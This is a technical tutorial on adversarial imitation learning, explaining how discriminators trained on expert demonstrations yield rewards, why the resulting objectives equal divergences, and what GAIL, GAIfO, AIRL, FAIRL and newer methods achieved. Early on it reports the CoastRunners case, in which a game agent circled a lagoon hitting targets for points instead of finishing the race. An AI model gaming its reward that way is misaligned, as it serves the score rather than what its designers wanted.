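# Reward functions from discriminators trained on expert demonstrations: how they work and what they can tell an agent to do

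## Why learn a reward from demonstrations at all?

In imitation learning, an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it. One family of methods trains a classifier, called the discriminator, to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's. The classifier's output serves as the agent's reward, so nobody has to write down what counts as success. These methods grew out of reinforcement learning and two older ways of using demonstrations, and they take most of their vocabulary from them.

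### Reinforcement learning with a robot arm

A robot arm might have to lift a block off a table. The *state* at each time step consists of the angles and speeds of the joints and the position of the block. The agent picks an *action*, here a command to the motors, and physics determines the next state. The rule for picking actions is the *policy*, written π(a|s), which gives the probability of action a in state s. After each action the agent receives a number, the *reward* r(s,a). The designer might give +1 for each step on which the block is off the table and 0 for every other step.

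The agent's aim is to collect reward over time, but a plain sum over an endless task could be infinite. The usual fix is the *discounted return*,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, works out the simplest case: a reward of 1 at every step, with γ = 0.9, adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. So an arm that had the block in the air from the start would earn 10, while an arm that fumbles for twenty steps first would earn 0.9²⁰ × 10, or about 1.2. Discounting favours speed without anyone asking for it.

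*Reinforcement learning* searches by trial and error for a policy with a high expected return. The algorithm runs the current policy, observes which actions led to more return, and makes those actions more likely. The reward is the algorithm's only information about what the designer wanted.

### Why the reward is hard to write

The +1 reward describes the task well enough, but it is hard to learn from. An untrained arm almost never lifts anything, so its rewards are almost all zero and give the algorithm nothing to improve on. Designers therefore add rewards for partial progress.

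MotrixLab's *Franka Lift Cube*, which documents a very similar training task, gives an example of such a reward. Its approach term is 1.5 × (1 − tanh(d/0.1)), where d is the distance in metres from the hand to the cube, so the term is 1.5 at contact and about 0.36 at 0.1 metres. A lifting term with a weight of 30 switches on when the cube is more than 0.04 metres high and the hand is within 0.05 metres of it. The hand condition is presumably there so that the arm gets no lifting reward for batting the cube into the air. Each of these numbers is a designer's guess about what will lead the arm to lift the cube and what might lead it to do something else.

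Guesses like these can fail badly. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would say the point of the game is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers used the score as the reward because they assumed it would track progress in the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass so that the targets had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the course, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

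The algorithm had learned the better policy for the reward it was given, because an agent that circles forever collecting points scores more than one that finishes the course. Google DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, meaning one that the agent receives on the way to the goal, and points out that here the shaping changed which policy was optimal.

OpenAI proposed several remedies, including learning from demonstrations. Nearly every human player would try to finish the race, so an agent that imitated them would too. The same argument applies to tasks that have no score. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, where a driver constantly trades off several aims and would struggle to write down how much each should count. Many tasks are easier to show than to specify, as *Is Behavior Cloning All You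 Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) notes of robotic grasping. A person can guide the robot's arm through a lift in a few seconds, and the recorded sequence of states and actions is called a *demonstration*.

### Copying the expert's actions

The simplest way to use demonstrations is *behavioural cloning*, which doesn't use rewards. It fits a policy by supervised learning, treating each recorded state as an input and the expert's action in that state as the correct output, typically by maximising the sum of log π(a|s) over the recorded pairs. It requires no trial and error, so the arm need not move until training is over.

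Suppose the cloned policy picks a wrong action with probability ε in the kinds of state the expert visited. One mistake can leave the gripper at an angle that appears in no demonstration. The policy has no training data there, so it may well err again, and keep erring for the rest of the task. This is called *compounding error*. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the worst case: over T steps, the expected number of mistakes can be on the order of T²ε, compared with Tε if each mistake were isolated. With a hundred steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the expected number of mistakes would be 0.1 if they were isolated, but could reach about ten if they compounded.

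They also showed this happening in two video games. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a controller cloned from a human player's steering kept falling off the track. More laps from the expert did not help, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned controller, which often ended up pressed against one, had no example of how to get out. In their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), the learner plays, the expert gives the right action for the states the learner actually reached, and the learner is retrained on everything collected so far. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off the track. DAgger requires the expert to be available throughout training.

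More recently, Foster and colleagues proved that the quadratic growth is avoidable. Cloning with the logarithmic loss above needs no more demonstrations for a long task than for a short one if the total reward has a fixed range, the learner can represent the expert's policy, and the set of candidate policies is not too complex. However, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) showed that when actions are continuous, such as a robot's motor torques, a smooth, deterministic imitator can suffer an error that grows exponentially with the length of the task, relative to its error on the expert's data. This holds even in systems that damp out disturbances by themselves, and for any algorithm that learns from the recordings alone, though sufficiently varied demonstrations or more elaborate policies can get around it.

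Robotics practitioners have moved towards more elaborate policies. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that nearly every large robot policy of recent years predicts a short sequence of actions at a time, and that part of the benefit is less compounding error. Behavioural cloning is thus a standard tool in robotics, and the case against it is narrower than the older papers suggest. But it still gives the agent no way to find out, by acting, where its own errors lead.

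### Looking for the expert's reward

A cloned policy reproduces how the expert acts. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) contrasts this with *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to explain why the expert acts that way. Ordinary reinforcement learning derives a policy from a reward, whereas the inverse problem, which Ng and Russell (2000) took up in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is to find a reward that would make the observed behaviour optimal. Many rewards fit the same behaviour (a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour), a difficulty that needs separate treatment.

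A learned reward can still apply when the situation differs from the one in which the demonstrations were recorded. For example, the goal "lift the block" still makes sense with a taller table or a different arm, when the original motor commands no longer would. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) quotes Ng and Russell's view that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The learner also practises in the environment during training, so it meets the states that its own mistakes produce and has a chance to correct them. It can imitate the expert well even without recovering the expert's reward. Abbeel and Ng proved that, if that reward is a weighted sum of known features, their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the expert's own reward.

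What held the approach back was the cost of computing it. The classical procedure is a loop inside a loop:

1. Start with a guess at the reward.
2. Solve the whole reinforcement learning problem for that reward.
3. Compare the resulting behaviour with the demonstrations.
4. Change the reward so that the expert scores better than the learner, and return to step 2.

Swamy and colleagues proved that in the worst case such algorithms need a number of interactions that grows like |A|ᵀ, where |A| is the number of available actions and T is the number of steps. With four actions and twenty steps, that is already about a trillion. Most real problems need fewer, but as Swamy and colleagues point out, it is still odd to turn the fairly easy problem of imitation into a hard problem that the computer must solve over and over. In *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery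 with Q-Score Matching*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still call the alternation between reward and policy a major bottleneck. Their method avoids this alternation, and it trained two to three times faster than the fastest alternatives in most of their tests.

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) asked why one should spend computation learning a reward function, which does not itself specify the agent's actions, if the aim is only to act like the expert. Their answer relies on a way of describing behaviour without reference to reward.

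### Counting what a policy does

The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

ρ(s,a) = (1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ × P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t)

The factor (1 − γ) makes the values sum to one; Ho and Ermon leave it out. For example, in a toy version of the block task, the block is either on the table or in the air, and γ = 0.5. Steps 0, 1, 2 and 3 have weights of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, and the weights keep halving after that. The expert lifts the block at step 0 and holds it from then on. The agent waits one step, then lifts the block and holds it.

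| State and action | Expert's occupancy | Agent's occupancy |
|---|---|---|
| On the table, wait | 0 | 0.5 |
| On the table, lift | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| In the air, hold | 0.5 | 0.25 |

We can compute the return under any reward from these numbers by multiplying each pair's occupancy by its reward, adding up the products, and dividing by (1 − γ). With a reward of +1 for holding the block in the air, the expert's return is 0.5/0.5 = 1 and the agent's is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. An agent with the same occupancy measure as the expert would therefore earn the same return under whatever reward the expert had in mind, without needing to know that reward.

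Ho and Ermon showed that, with no restriction or penalty on the reward, running inverse reinforcement learning and then training a policy on the reward it finds yields a policy whose occupancy measure equals the expert's. Each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy, so matching the expert's measure means matching the expert's behaviour.

Nobody can fill in the table outside toy examples. A real robot arm has continuous joint angles and rarely passes through the same state twice, so a few dozen demonstrations leave almost every entry at zero. An agent that matched those zeros exactly would have to avoid every situation missing from the demonstrations. The comparison therefore has to generalise from the recorded pairs to similar ones, which a classifier can be trained to do.

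### Letting a classifier do the comparing

A *binary classifier* is a function, today usually a neural network, that estimates the probability that an input belongs to one of two classes. A spam filter is a familiar example. The network first computes a single number z, the *logit*, which can take any value from minus to plus infinity. The *sigmoid* function then squeezes it into a probability:

D = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

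A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives about 0.88, and a logit of −2 gives about 0.12. The logit z is the logarithm of the odds, log(D / (1 − D)), where D is the probability. Training adjusts the network to assign high probability to the correct label on labeled examples.

In imitation learning, nobody has to label the pairs by hand, because we already know whether each came from the expert's demonstrations or the agent's own practice. Let D(s,a) be the estimated probability that a pair came from the expert, and suppose the classifier trains on equal numbers of pairs from each side, drawn in the proportions shown in the table. "In the air, hold" is twice as common among the expert's pairs as among the agent's, so the best estimate is D = 2/3, with a logit of log 2, about 0.69. "On the table, lift" gets the same value. "On the table, wait" never occurs among the expert's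 pairs, so its D approaches 0 and its logit falls without limit.

If the agent's reward rises with D, waiting earns little and lifting and holding earn a lot, so reinforcement learning will push the agent to stop waiting. As the agent's behaviour changes, the classifier needs fresh examples of it, so the two train in alternation, and no step has to solve a full reinforcement learning problem. GAIL, the method in Ho and Ermon's paper, was the first widely used version. The agent is never told that the task is to lift a block, and is rewarded only to the extent that the classifier rates its behaviour as likely to be the expert's.

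## How is a discriminator trained and turned into a reward?

Adversarial imitation learning starts with a fixed set of demonstrations and two untrained networks, a policy and a discriminator. Training then repeats a short loop:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the state-action pairs it produces.
2. Train the discriminator on these pairs and on pairs from the demonstrations, so that D(s,a) rises on the expert's pairs and falls on the agent's.
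3. Use D(s,a) to compute a reward for each of the agent's pairs.
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning on those rewards, and return to step 1.

In step 2 the discriminator's weights move so as to increase

E_expert[log D(s,a)] + E_agent[log(1 − D(s,a))]

where the first term is an average over the expert's pairs and the second an average over the agent's. With its sign flipped, this is the *cross-entropy* loss that most classifiers use. It punishes confident mistakes hardest: an expert pair with D = 0.9 contributes log 0.9, or about −0.11, while an expert pair with D = 0.1 contributes −2.30.

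In each round of GAIL, Ho and Ermon take one gradient step on the discriminator and then one step on the policy. They update the policy with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far the action probabilities can move in a single update. They wanted that limit because their estimates of the policy gradient are noisy. The limit probably also helps because the discriminator has only seen pairs from recent policies, so a policy that changed a lot in one step could reach situations where the scores are unreliable.

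Ho and Ermon label the classes the other way round, so their D is close to 1 for the agent's pairs, and their policy minimises a cost of log D. If D is instead the probability that a pair came from the expert, the same cost becomes a reward of −log(1 − D).

### Why the policy still needs reinforcement learning

GAIL takes its name from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator network produces images and a discriminator tries to tell them apart from real ones. A GAN needs no reinforcement learning because the generator's pixels go straight into the discriminator, which makes the two networks one differentiable function. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing derivatives in neural networks, calculates how a small change in each of the generator's weights would affect D, and training moves each weight in the direction that raises D.

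In imitation learning, the environment sits between the policy and the discriminator. The policy outputs a motor command, physics turns that command into a new state, and the policy responds to the new state with another command. Backpropagating through this chain requires the derivative of each state with respect to the command before it. Real robots and many simulators don't provide these derivatives.

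The algorithm can still compute how D depends on the action in a given state. It could use this to make the arm's present movement look more like the expert's, but if the arm has drifted away from the block, it has to return to the states the expert visits. The benefit of turning back appears only in the scores of state-action pairs several steps later.

Reinforcement learning handles this by trial and error. GAIL estimates the direction in which to change the policy's weights θ as an average, over the recorded pairs, of

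∇_θ log π(a|s) × Q(s,a)

where Q(s,a) is the discounted sum of discriminator rewards that the agent can expect from that pair onwards. The formula contains no derivative of the environment. The price is noise, since the algorithm has to estimate Q from a limited number of attempts, and so it needs a lot of practice.

### What an ideal discriminator computes

Suppose the discriminator had unlimited data and could take any value at each pair independently of its values elsewhere. Writing ρ_E for the expert's occupancy measure and ρ_π for the agent's, we can then expand the training objective into a sum over pairs:

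Σ [ρ_E(s,a) log D(s,a) + ρ_π(s,a) log(1 − D(s,a))]

The value of D at one pair appears only in that pair's term, so we can maximise each term separately, as Ho and Ermon do in their appendix. The derivative of a term with respect to D is

ρ_E / D − ρ_π / (1 − D)

Setting this to zero gives ρ_E (1 − D) = ρ_π D, and therefore

D* = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π)

Each term is concave in D, so this is a maximum. The odds D*/(1 − D*) equal ρ_E/ρ_π, and since the logit is the log of the odds,

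log D* − log(1 − D*) = log(ρ_E / ρ_π)

The classifier is trained only on labeled pairs, but its logit estimates the log of the ratio between how often the expert visits a pair and how often the agent does. This makes it unnecessary to estimate either occupancy measure separately.

Real discriminators fall short of this ideal, sometimes by design. If a batch contains twice as many agent pairs as expert pairs and the loss counts every pair equally, all the ideal logits drop by log 2, or about 0.69. A large network can also memorise a small set of demonstrations, so that D approaches 1 on those pairs and the logit grows without limit. A common precaution is label smoothing. *TAD* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), for example, trains its discriminator towards 0.9 on expert data and 0.1 on agent data instead of 1 and 0. This keeps the ideal D between 0.1 and 0.9 and its logit between −2.2 and 2.2. The network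 then no longer estimates the exact log-ratio, but no single pair can dominate the reward.

### Three rewards from one discriminator

Three formulas for turning D into a reward are in common use:

- log D − log(1 − D), the log-ratio reward, which is simply the logit
- −log(1 − D), the reward in GAIL
- log D

The log-ratio form comes from AIRL, a method by Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) that also gives the discriminator a special structure. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) uses log D to train a language model. The discriminator compares whole responses from the model with human demonstrations, using only eight features of each response, including its length and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness.

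To see how the formulas differ, suppose the block task has only three state-action pairs: lifting with a firm grip (A), adjusting the grip (B), and waiting with the gripper open (C). The expert spends most of its time on A, and the agent spends half its time on C.

| Pair | Expert's occupancy | Agent's occupancy | D | log D − log(1 − D) | −log(1 − D) | log D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.778 | 1.25 | 1.50 | −0.25 |
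| B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.455 | −0.18 | 0.61 | −0.79 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.091 | −2.30 | 0.10 | −2.40 |

For A, the ideal discriminator outputs 0.70/(0.70 + 0.20) = 0.778. The expert visits A 3.5 times as often as the agent, so the log-ratio reward is log 3.5 = 1.25. In every row, the log-ratio reward is the sum of the two columns to its right.

All three formulas increase with D, so they all give A a higher reward than B and B a higher reward than C, but the gaps differ. Under −log(1 − D), moving from B to A gains 0.90 and moving from C to B gains 0.51. Under log D, the same moves gain 0.54 and 1.61, so the agent gains more by moving from C to B than from B to A. The log-ratio reward gives larger gains than either formula for both moves, 1.43 and 2.12. The rewards also differ in sign, since −log(1 − D) is never negative and log D is never positive. This matters a great deal when the agent's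 actions can end an episode early.

The expert spends a quarter of its time on pair B, so B is part of doing the task properly, but its log-ratio reward is slightly negative because the agent already does it more than the expert. The reward therefore compares the expert with the current agent, and it changes whenever the agent changes. Suppose the next policy updates move the agent's occupancies to 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30. After the discriminator is retrained on the agent's new behavior, the log-ratio rewards are 0.34, 0.22 and −1.79. B's reward is now positive, although the demonstrations have not changed.

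If the agent ever matched the expert exactly, D would be 0.5 everywhere. For every pair, the log-ratio reward would be 0 and the other two would be 0.69 and −0.69, so the discriminator would give the agent no reason to prefer one pair to another.

### The original GAIL experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. Three were classic reinforcement learning tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The other six used the physics simulator MuJoCo, and most involved making a simulated body run. The most complex body was a humanoid with 376 observed quantities and 17 motor outputs. The experts were policies that the researchers had first trained with TRPO on each task's true reward. They trained GAIL without that reward, then used it to score the results.

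Each demonstration consisted of about 50 state-action pairs. The researchers varied the number of demonstrations and compared GAIL with behavioural cloning and with two older apprenticeship learning methods that assume a simple form for the reward. These are the average scores on seven of the tasks with the smallest set of demonstrations:

| Task | Demonstrations | Expert | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | GAIL's practice steps |
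|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1 | 200 | 72 | 200 | 1.5 million |
| Reacher | 4 | −4 | −11 | −67 | 10 million |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | 4,463 | −494 | 4,516 | 25 million |
| Hopper | 4 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,614 | 25 million |
| Walker | 4 | 6,717 | 32 | 4,878 | 25 million |
| Ant | 4 | 4,228 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 25 million |
| Humanoid | 80 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 75 million |

On the running tasks, GAIL learned to run as well as the expert on HalfCheetah and Hopper from four demonstrations, or about 200 pairs, while the cloned policies barely moved or did worse than acting at random. More data helped cloning a lot on some tasks. With 25 demonstrations, it scored 3,384 on Hopper, close to the expert. Its scores on Walker were erratic, falling from 5,947 with 11 demonstrations to 1,599 with 25. On Humanoid, it never got past 60 percent of the expert's score, even with 240 demonstrations.

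Cloning beat GAIL on Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm has to touch a target. With four demonstrations, GAIL did worse than a random policy, which scores about −43. A small bonus for varied actions raised GAIL's score to −32, still well below cloning's. Ho and Ermon don't explain GAIL's poor result. Plausibly, reaching movements are so short that a cloned policy has little time to drift away from the demonstrations, which makes GAIL's main advantage less important.

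GAIL reduced the number of demonstrations needed, but Ho and Ermon note that it took about as much interaction with the environment as TRPO had needed to train the experts from the true reward. For Humanoid that meant 75 million steps, which would take a physical robot acting twenty times a second about six weeks without a break. They suggested starting from a cloned policy to shorten training. Later methods such as DAC, which learn from stored practice data as well as fresh data, needed less interaction.

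### Discriminators that do not see actions

GAIL's discriminator takes the expert's actions as input, but many recordings don't contain them. A video of a person lifting a block shows where the hand and the block are at each moment, but not the commands that moved the hand. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018) addressed this with GAIfO, whose discriminator scores *transitions*, meaning pairs (s,s′) of a state and the next state.

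Little else has to change. In place of the occupancy measure over states and actions, GAIfO uses one over transitions:

ρ(s,s′) = Σₐ P(s′|s,a) π(a|s) × Σₜ γᵗ P(the agent is in state s at step t)

The first sum is the probability of moving from s to s′ under the policy, whichever action causes the move. The derivation of the ideal discriminator goes through as before, so its logit is the log of the ratio of the two transition occupancies. (Torabi and colleagues also use D near 1 for the agent, so their formulas need converting.)

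Only one policy can produce a given state-action occupancy measure, but several may produce the same transition occupancies, for example if two motor commands have the same effect. Torabi and colleagues accept this because they want the agent to have the same effect on the world as the expert, whatever commands it uses. In their simulations, GAIfO performed comparably to methods that are given the expert's actions. When the demonstrations were raw video, it did much better than earlier methods that learn from observation alone.

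A discriminator can also score single states, as *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) describes, but this discards more information. For example, suppose a robot wipes a table in circles and the state records only the position of its hand. Wiping clockwise and wiping anticlockwise visit the same positions equally often, so a discriminator on states can't distinguish them, while a discriminator on transitions can. Torabi and colleagues likewise warn that matching states alone may fail on cyclic tasks. AIRL can't drop the actions, because its discriminator includes the agent's action probabilities.

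Matching transitions assumes that the agent can make them. *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (2023) points out that some demonstrated transitions may be impossible for the agent if the demonstrator has a longer arm or stronger motors. The discriminator could then always distinguish the agent's transitions from the demonstrator's, and the agent would lose reward for a difference it cannot fix. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) uses the robot's experience to estimate which demonstrated transitions it could carry out, and weights the discriminator's training data accordingly.

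### The method in 2026

Plain GAIL is now mostly a baseline for newer methods. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher*, compared it with recent alternatives on six simulated tasks. On Fetch-pick, where a robot arm must grasp a block and place it at a goal, GAIL succeeded in 28 percent of attempts, with large differences between training runs. Behavioural cloning with a diffusion policy, a modern generative model that can represent several ways of doing a task, succeeded in 83 percent. Results on the other tasks were mixed, and GAIL outscored the same cloning method two to one on Hopper. Cloning has clearly improved since 2016, so the gaps in Ho and Ermon's table don't show how well cloning performs today.

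Wan and colleagues' own method, FA-OPD, keeps the adversarial loop and the log-ratio reward but builds the discriminator differently. Its core is a flow-matching model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic samples, in this case state-action pairs. The model has a switch that says whether it should imitate the expert's pairs or the agent's. To score a pair, FA-OPD measures how badly the model fits it under each setting. The log-ratio reward then works out as

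r(s,a) = (error under "agent" − error under "expert") / τ

where τ, a constant they set to 0.1, controls how sharply D responds. Without it, D was so close to 0 or 1 on most pairs that the reward became useless for training. They show that, as the model fits both sets of data, this reward approaches the log-ratio of the occupancies, up to a constant factor.

In each state the agent visits, the flow-matching model also generates an action that the expert might have taken, and training pulls the agent's action towards it. This resembles DAgger with a learned model in place of the expert. An agent trained with both the generated actions and the discriminator reward succeeded in 99.8 percent of attempts on Fetch-pick. With the discriminator reward alone, the agent learned more slowly and ended up performing worse.

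Demonstrations still have to be reasonably good. On Walker2d, when the experts had an average return of 5,357, FA-OPD reached 4,287 and the cloned diffusion policy reached 2,091. When the experts averaged only 265, FA-OPD reached 99 and the cloned policy reached 247. Wan and colleagues say this is because near-novice demonstrations give the discriminator no meaningful ratio to estimate.

Zhu and Wang applied the same reward to a much larger agent, a seven-billion-parameter robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction as input. The task was to put objects on a plate in simulation. The expert was another policy of the same design. They assumed they could watch it act but couldn't see the probabilities it assigned to actions, as might be the case with a proprietary robot. They collected 12,800 samples of the expert's joint positions once and never used the expert again. The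 discriminator is a small network that takes only the arm's eight joint positions at a single moment as input, without the objects, the actions or the previous state.

Although this discriminator receives so little information, the share of attempts in which the robot succeeded at some point rose from 26.2 to 76.6 percent. The expert reached 93.8 percent. A rival method with full access to the expert's action probabilities reached 81.6 percent with a fifth as many practice attempts. Each policy was tested on 256 attempts, and Zhu and Wang did not repeat the training to measure how much the results vary.

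An early version of Zhu and Wang's system gave the discriminator both states and actions and used the −log(1 − D) reward. Within a few steps the discriminator was almost 99.8 percent accurate, and the robot's success rate stayed at 25.4 percent. Weakening the discriminator lowered its accuracy to between 70 and 80 percent but didn't help. Switching to joint positions and the log-ratio reward didn't help either until they also raised the policy's learning rate, after which the success rate reached 68.8 percent. The runs differed in several settings, so the learning rate may not be the only cause of the improvement. But the comparison shows that a reward may look useless only because the policy hasn't had a proper chance to learn from it.

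Low accuracy is also hard to interpret. In theory, a discriminator that does no better than guessing means that the agent has matched the expert. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a tabletop ball game, GAIL's discriminator was right only 55 to 60 percent of the time, and its average loss of 0.68 was barely below the 0.69 of a classifier that always answers 0.5, but the agent still played badly. Probing the discriminator showed that its logit fell steadily as the player's peg moved away from the ball, so it had learned a sensible feature of expert play. But the differences in the logit were small, and the policy hadn't learned to use them.

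## What is the agent really maximising?

The log-ratio reward changes whenever the agent's behaviour does, so the agent has no fixed score to maximise. But with an ideal discriminator, the agent's average reward always measures how far its occupancy measure is from the expert's.

### The average reward is a divergence

The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) from a distribution P to a distribution Q is

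KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

It is zero when P and Q are equal and positive otherwise, and swapping P and Q generally changes its value. The ideal log-ratio reward for a pair is log(ρ_E/ρ_π), and the agent collects it as often as it visits the pair. Its average reward is therefore

Σ ρ_π log(ρ_E/ρ_π) = −KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E)

and its discounted return is this number divided by (1 − γ). Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, used this identity to explain what AIRL does.

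In the three-pair example, the agent spends 0.20 of its time lifting with a firm grip (A), 0.30 adjusting the grip (B) and 0.50 waiting with the gripper open (C). The average reward is

0.20 × 1.25 + 0.30 × (−0.18) + 0.50 × (−2.30) ≈ −0.955

so the divergence is 0.955, nearly all of it due to the waiting. After the update to 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30, the divergence is 0.325. The best possible average is zero, which the agent reaches only by matching the expert. An agent that lifted blocks better than the expert would score below zero, because it would behave differently.

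### Why only small steps are safe

The policy update treats the reward as fixed, although the reward depends on the policy. To see why this works, let the policy's weights θ change slightly and write ∂ρ for the resulting change in each occupancy. By the product rule, the change in −KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E) is

Σ ∂ρ × log(ρ_E/ρ_π) − Σ ρ_π × (∂ρ/ρ_π)

A policy-gradient step follows the left-hand sum, which is the change in average reward with D held fixed. The right-hand sum accounts for the change in the reward itself. It simplifies to Σ ∂ρ, which is zero because occupancies sum to one. So the direction that raises the fixed reward fastest also lowers the divergence fastest.

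That holds only at the current policy. For a step of any size from ρ_old to ρ_new, the exact relation is

KL(ρ_new‖ρ_E) = KL(ρ_new‖ρ_old) − (average of the old reward under ρ_new)

For small steps, halving the step roughly halves the gain in reward but cuts KL(ρ_new‖ρ_old) to a quarter, so a small enough step always helps, though a large one can do harm. After the update above, the rewards are 0.34, 0.22 and −1.79. If the agent could divide its time freely, it would maximise this reward by spending all its time on A. Its average reward under the old discriminator would rise from −0.325 to 0.336, but its divergence from the expert would also rise, from 0.325 to 0.357. The agent would have stopped adjusting its grip, which the expert does a quarter of the time.

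Overshooting like this is typical of fixed rewards. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the possible occupancy measures in a finite environment form a many-sided solid whose corners correspond to the deterministic policies. The return under a fixed reward is a linear function on that solid, so some corner always attains the maximum. The divergence from the expert is a curved function whose minimum can lie in the interior. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) proves that such curved goals cannot in general be written as a fixed reward. They can be written as a game in which the reward keeps responding to the policy, as in adversarial imitation.

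TRPO's limit on each update therefore does more than control noise. Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, suggest building the limit into the objective by subtracting a penalty for changes in the policy's action probabilities. If the penalty is at least as large as KL(ρ_new‖ρ_old), any policy that improves the penalised objective must be closer to the expert than the old policy was, however large the step. The discriminator still has to be retrained afterwards, and the guarantee doesn't apply to an agent that keeps optimising a frozen one.

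### Other rewards reduce other divergences

The KL divergence belongs to a family called *f-divergences*, which have the form

Σ ρ_E × f(ρ_π/ρ_E)

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. If the agent visits one pair slightly more often, the divergence changes at the rate f′(ρ_π/ρ_E), where f′ is the derivative of f. A reward of −f′(ρ_π/ρ_E) therefore makes a small policy step reduce that divergence. Because f is convex, this reward rises with the ratio u = ρ_E/ρ_π. The converse also holds: any reward that rises with u reduces some f-divergence.

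| Reward | In terms of u | Divergence that a small step reduces |
|---|---|---|
| log D − log(1 − D) | log u | KL(agent‖expert) |
| −log(1 − D) | log(1 + u) | Jensen–Shannon |
| log D | log(u/(1 + u)) | one without a common name |
| D/(1 − D) | u | KL(expert‖agent) |

Constants that don't affect the direction of the step are left out, which is harmless only if every episode has the same length.

The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares each distribution with the average of the two, m = (ρ_E + ρ_π)/2:

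JS = ½ KL(ρ_E‖m) + ½ KL(ρ_π‖m)

The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence is symmetric and never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. Substituting the ideal discriminator into its training objective gives 2 JS − log 4. GAIL's discriminator raises this objective and its policy lowers it, so the policy is minimising the JS divergence, as Ho and Ermon showed. In the three-pair example, the divergence starts at 0.18.

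Ghasemipour and colleagues also wanted a method for the opposite KL direction, KL(expert‖agent). They rejected the ratio u as a reward because its average under the agent is always Σ ρ_π × ρ_E/ρ_π = 1, and concluded that it gives the policy no signal. Their method, FAIRL, instead uses the reward −u log u, whose average under the agent is exactly −KL(ρ_E‖ρ_π).

A reward with the correct average can still give the wrong step. FAIRL's rewards for the three pairs are −4.38, 0.15 and 0.23. They average to the correct −0.716, but the agent gets its worst reward for lifting and its best for waiting, so a small step with D fixed takes it further from the expert. The sum that vanished for the log-ratio reward does not vanish here. Adding it back turns −u log u into u, the plain ratio, which gives the right step even though its average is useless.

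FAIRL nevertheless worked well in their experiments. On simulated running tasks with four demonstrations, these were the average scores:

| Task | Behavioural cloning | AIRL | FAIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −62 | 8,043 | 7,924 |
| Ant | 82 | 6,024 | 6,607 |
| Walker | 1,804 | 3,979 | 4,297 |
| Hopper | 1,435 | 3,393 | 3,379 |

A possible explanation is that FAIRL's reward does rise with u when the agent visits a pair more than about 2.7 times as often as the expert, which is common when the agent behaves very differently. Ghasemipour and colleagues concluded that adversarial methods beat cloning because they match the states the expert visits, not because of the direction of the KL divergence. The methods' advantage over cloning supports the claim about matching states. The claim about the KL direction is less secure, because FAIRL's steps do not follow the divergence it is named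 for. The study also used only three training runs per setting.

Another experiment replaced the demonstrations with points in space generated by a short program. One simulated arm learned to trace a wave on an imaginary cylinder, and another learned to push an object towards a target, though much less well than with the task's own reward. The method makes the agent's behaviour resemble whatever distribution the classifier is given as the expert's, whether or not an expert produced it.

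### Passing an obstacle on the left or the right

If the agent can match the expert exactly, all these divergences have the same minimum. Arenz and Neumann point out that the choice of divergence matters when it can't. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an expert driver who passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half. Many robot policies choose actions from a bell curve, which has one peak. Such a policy can steer reliably to one side, or it can spread its choices over both sides, with its peak in the middle, where the obstacle is.

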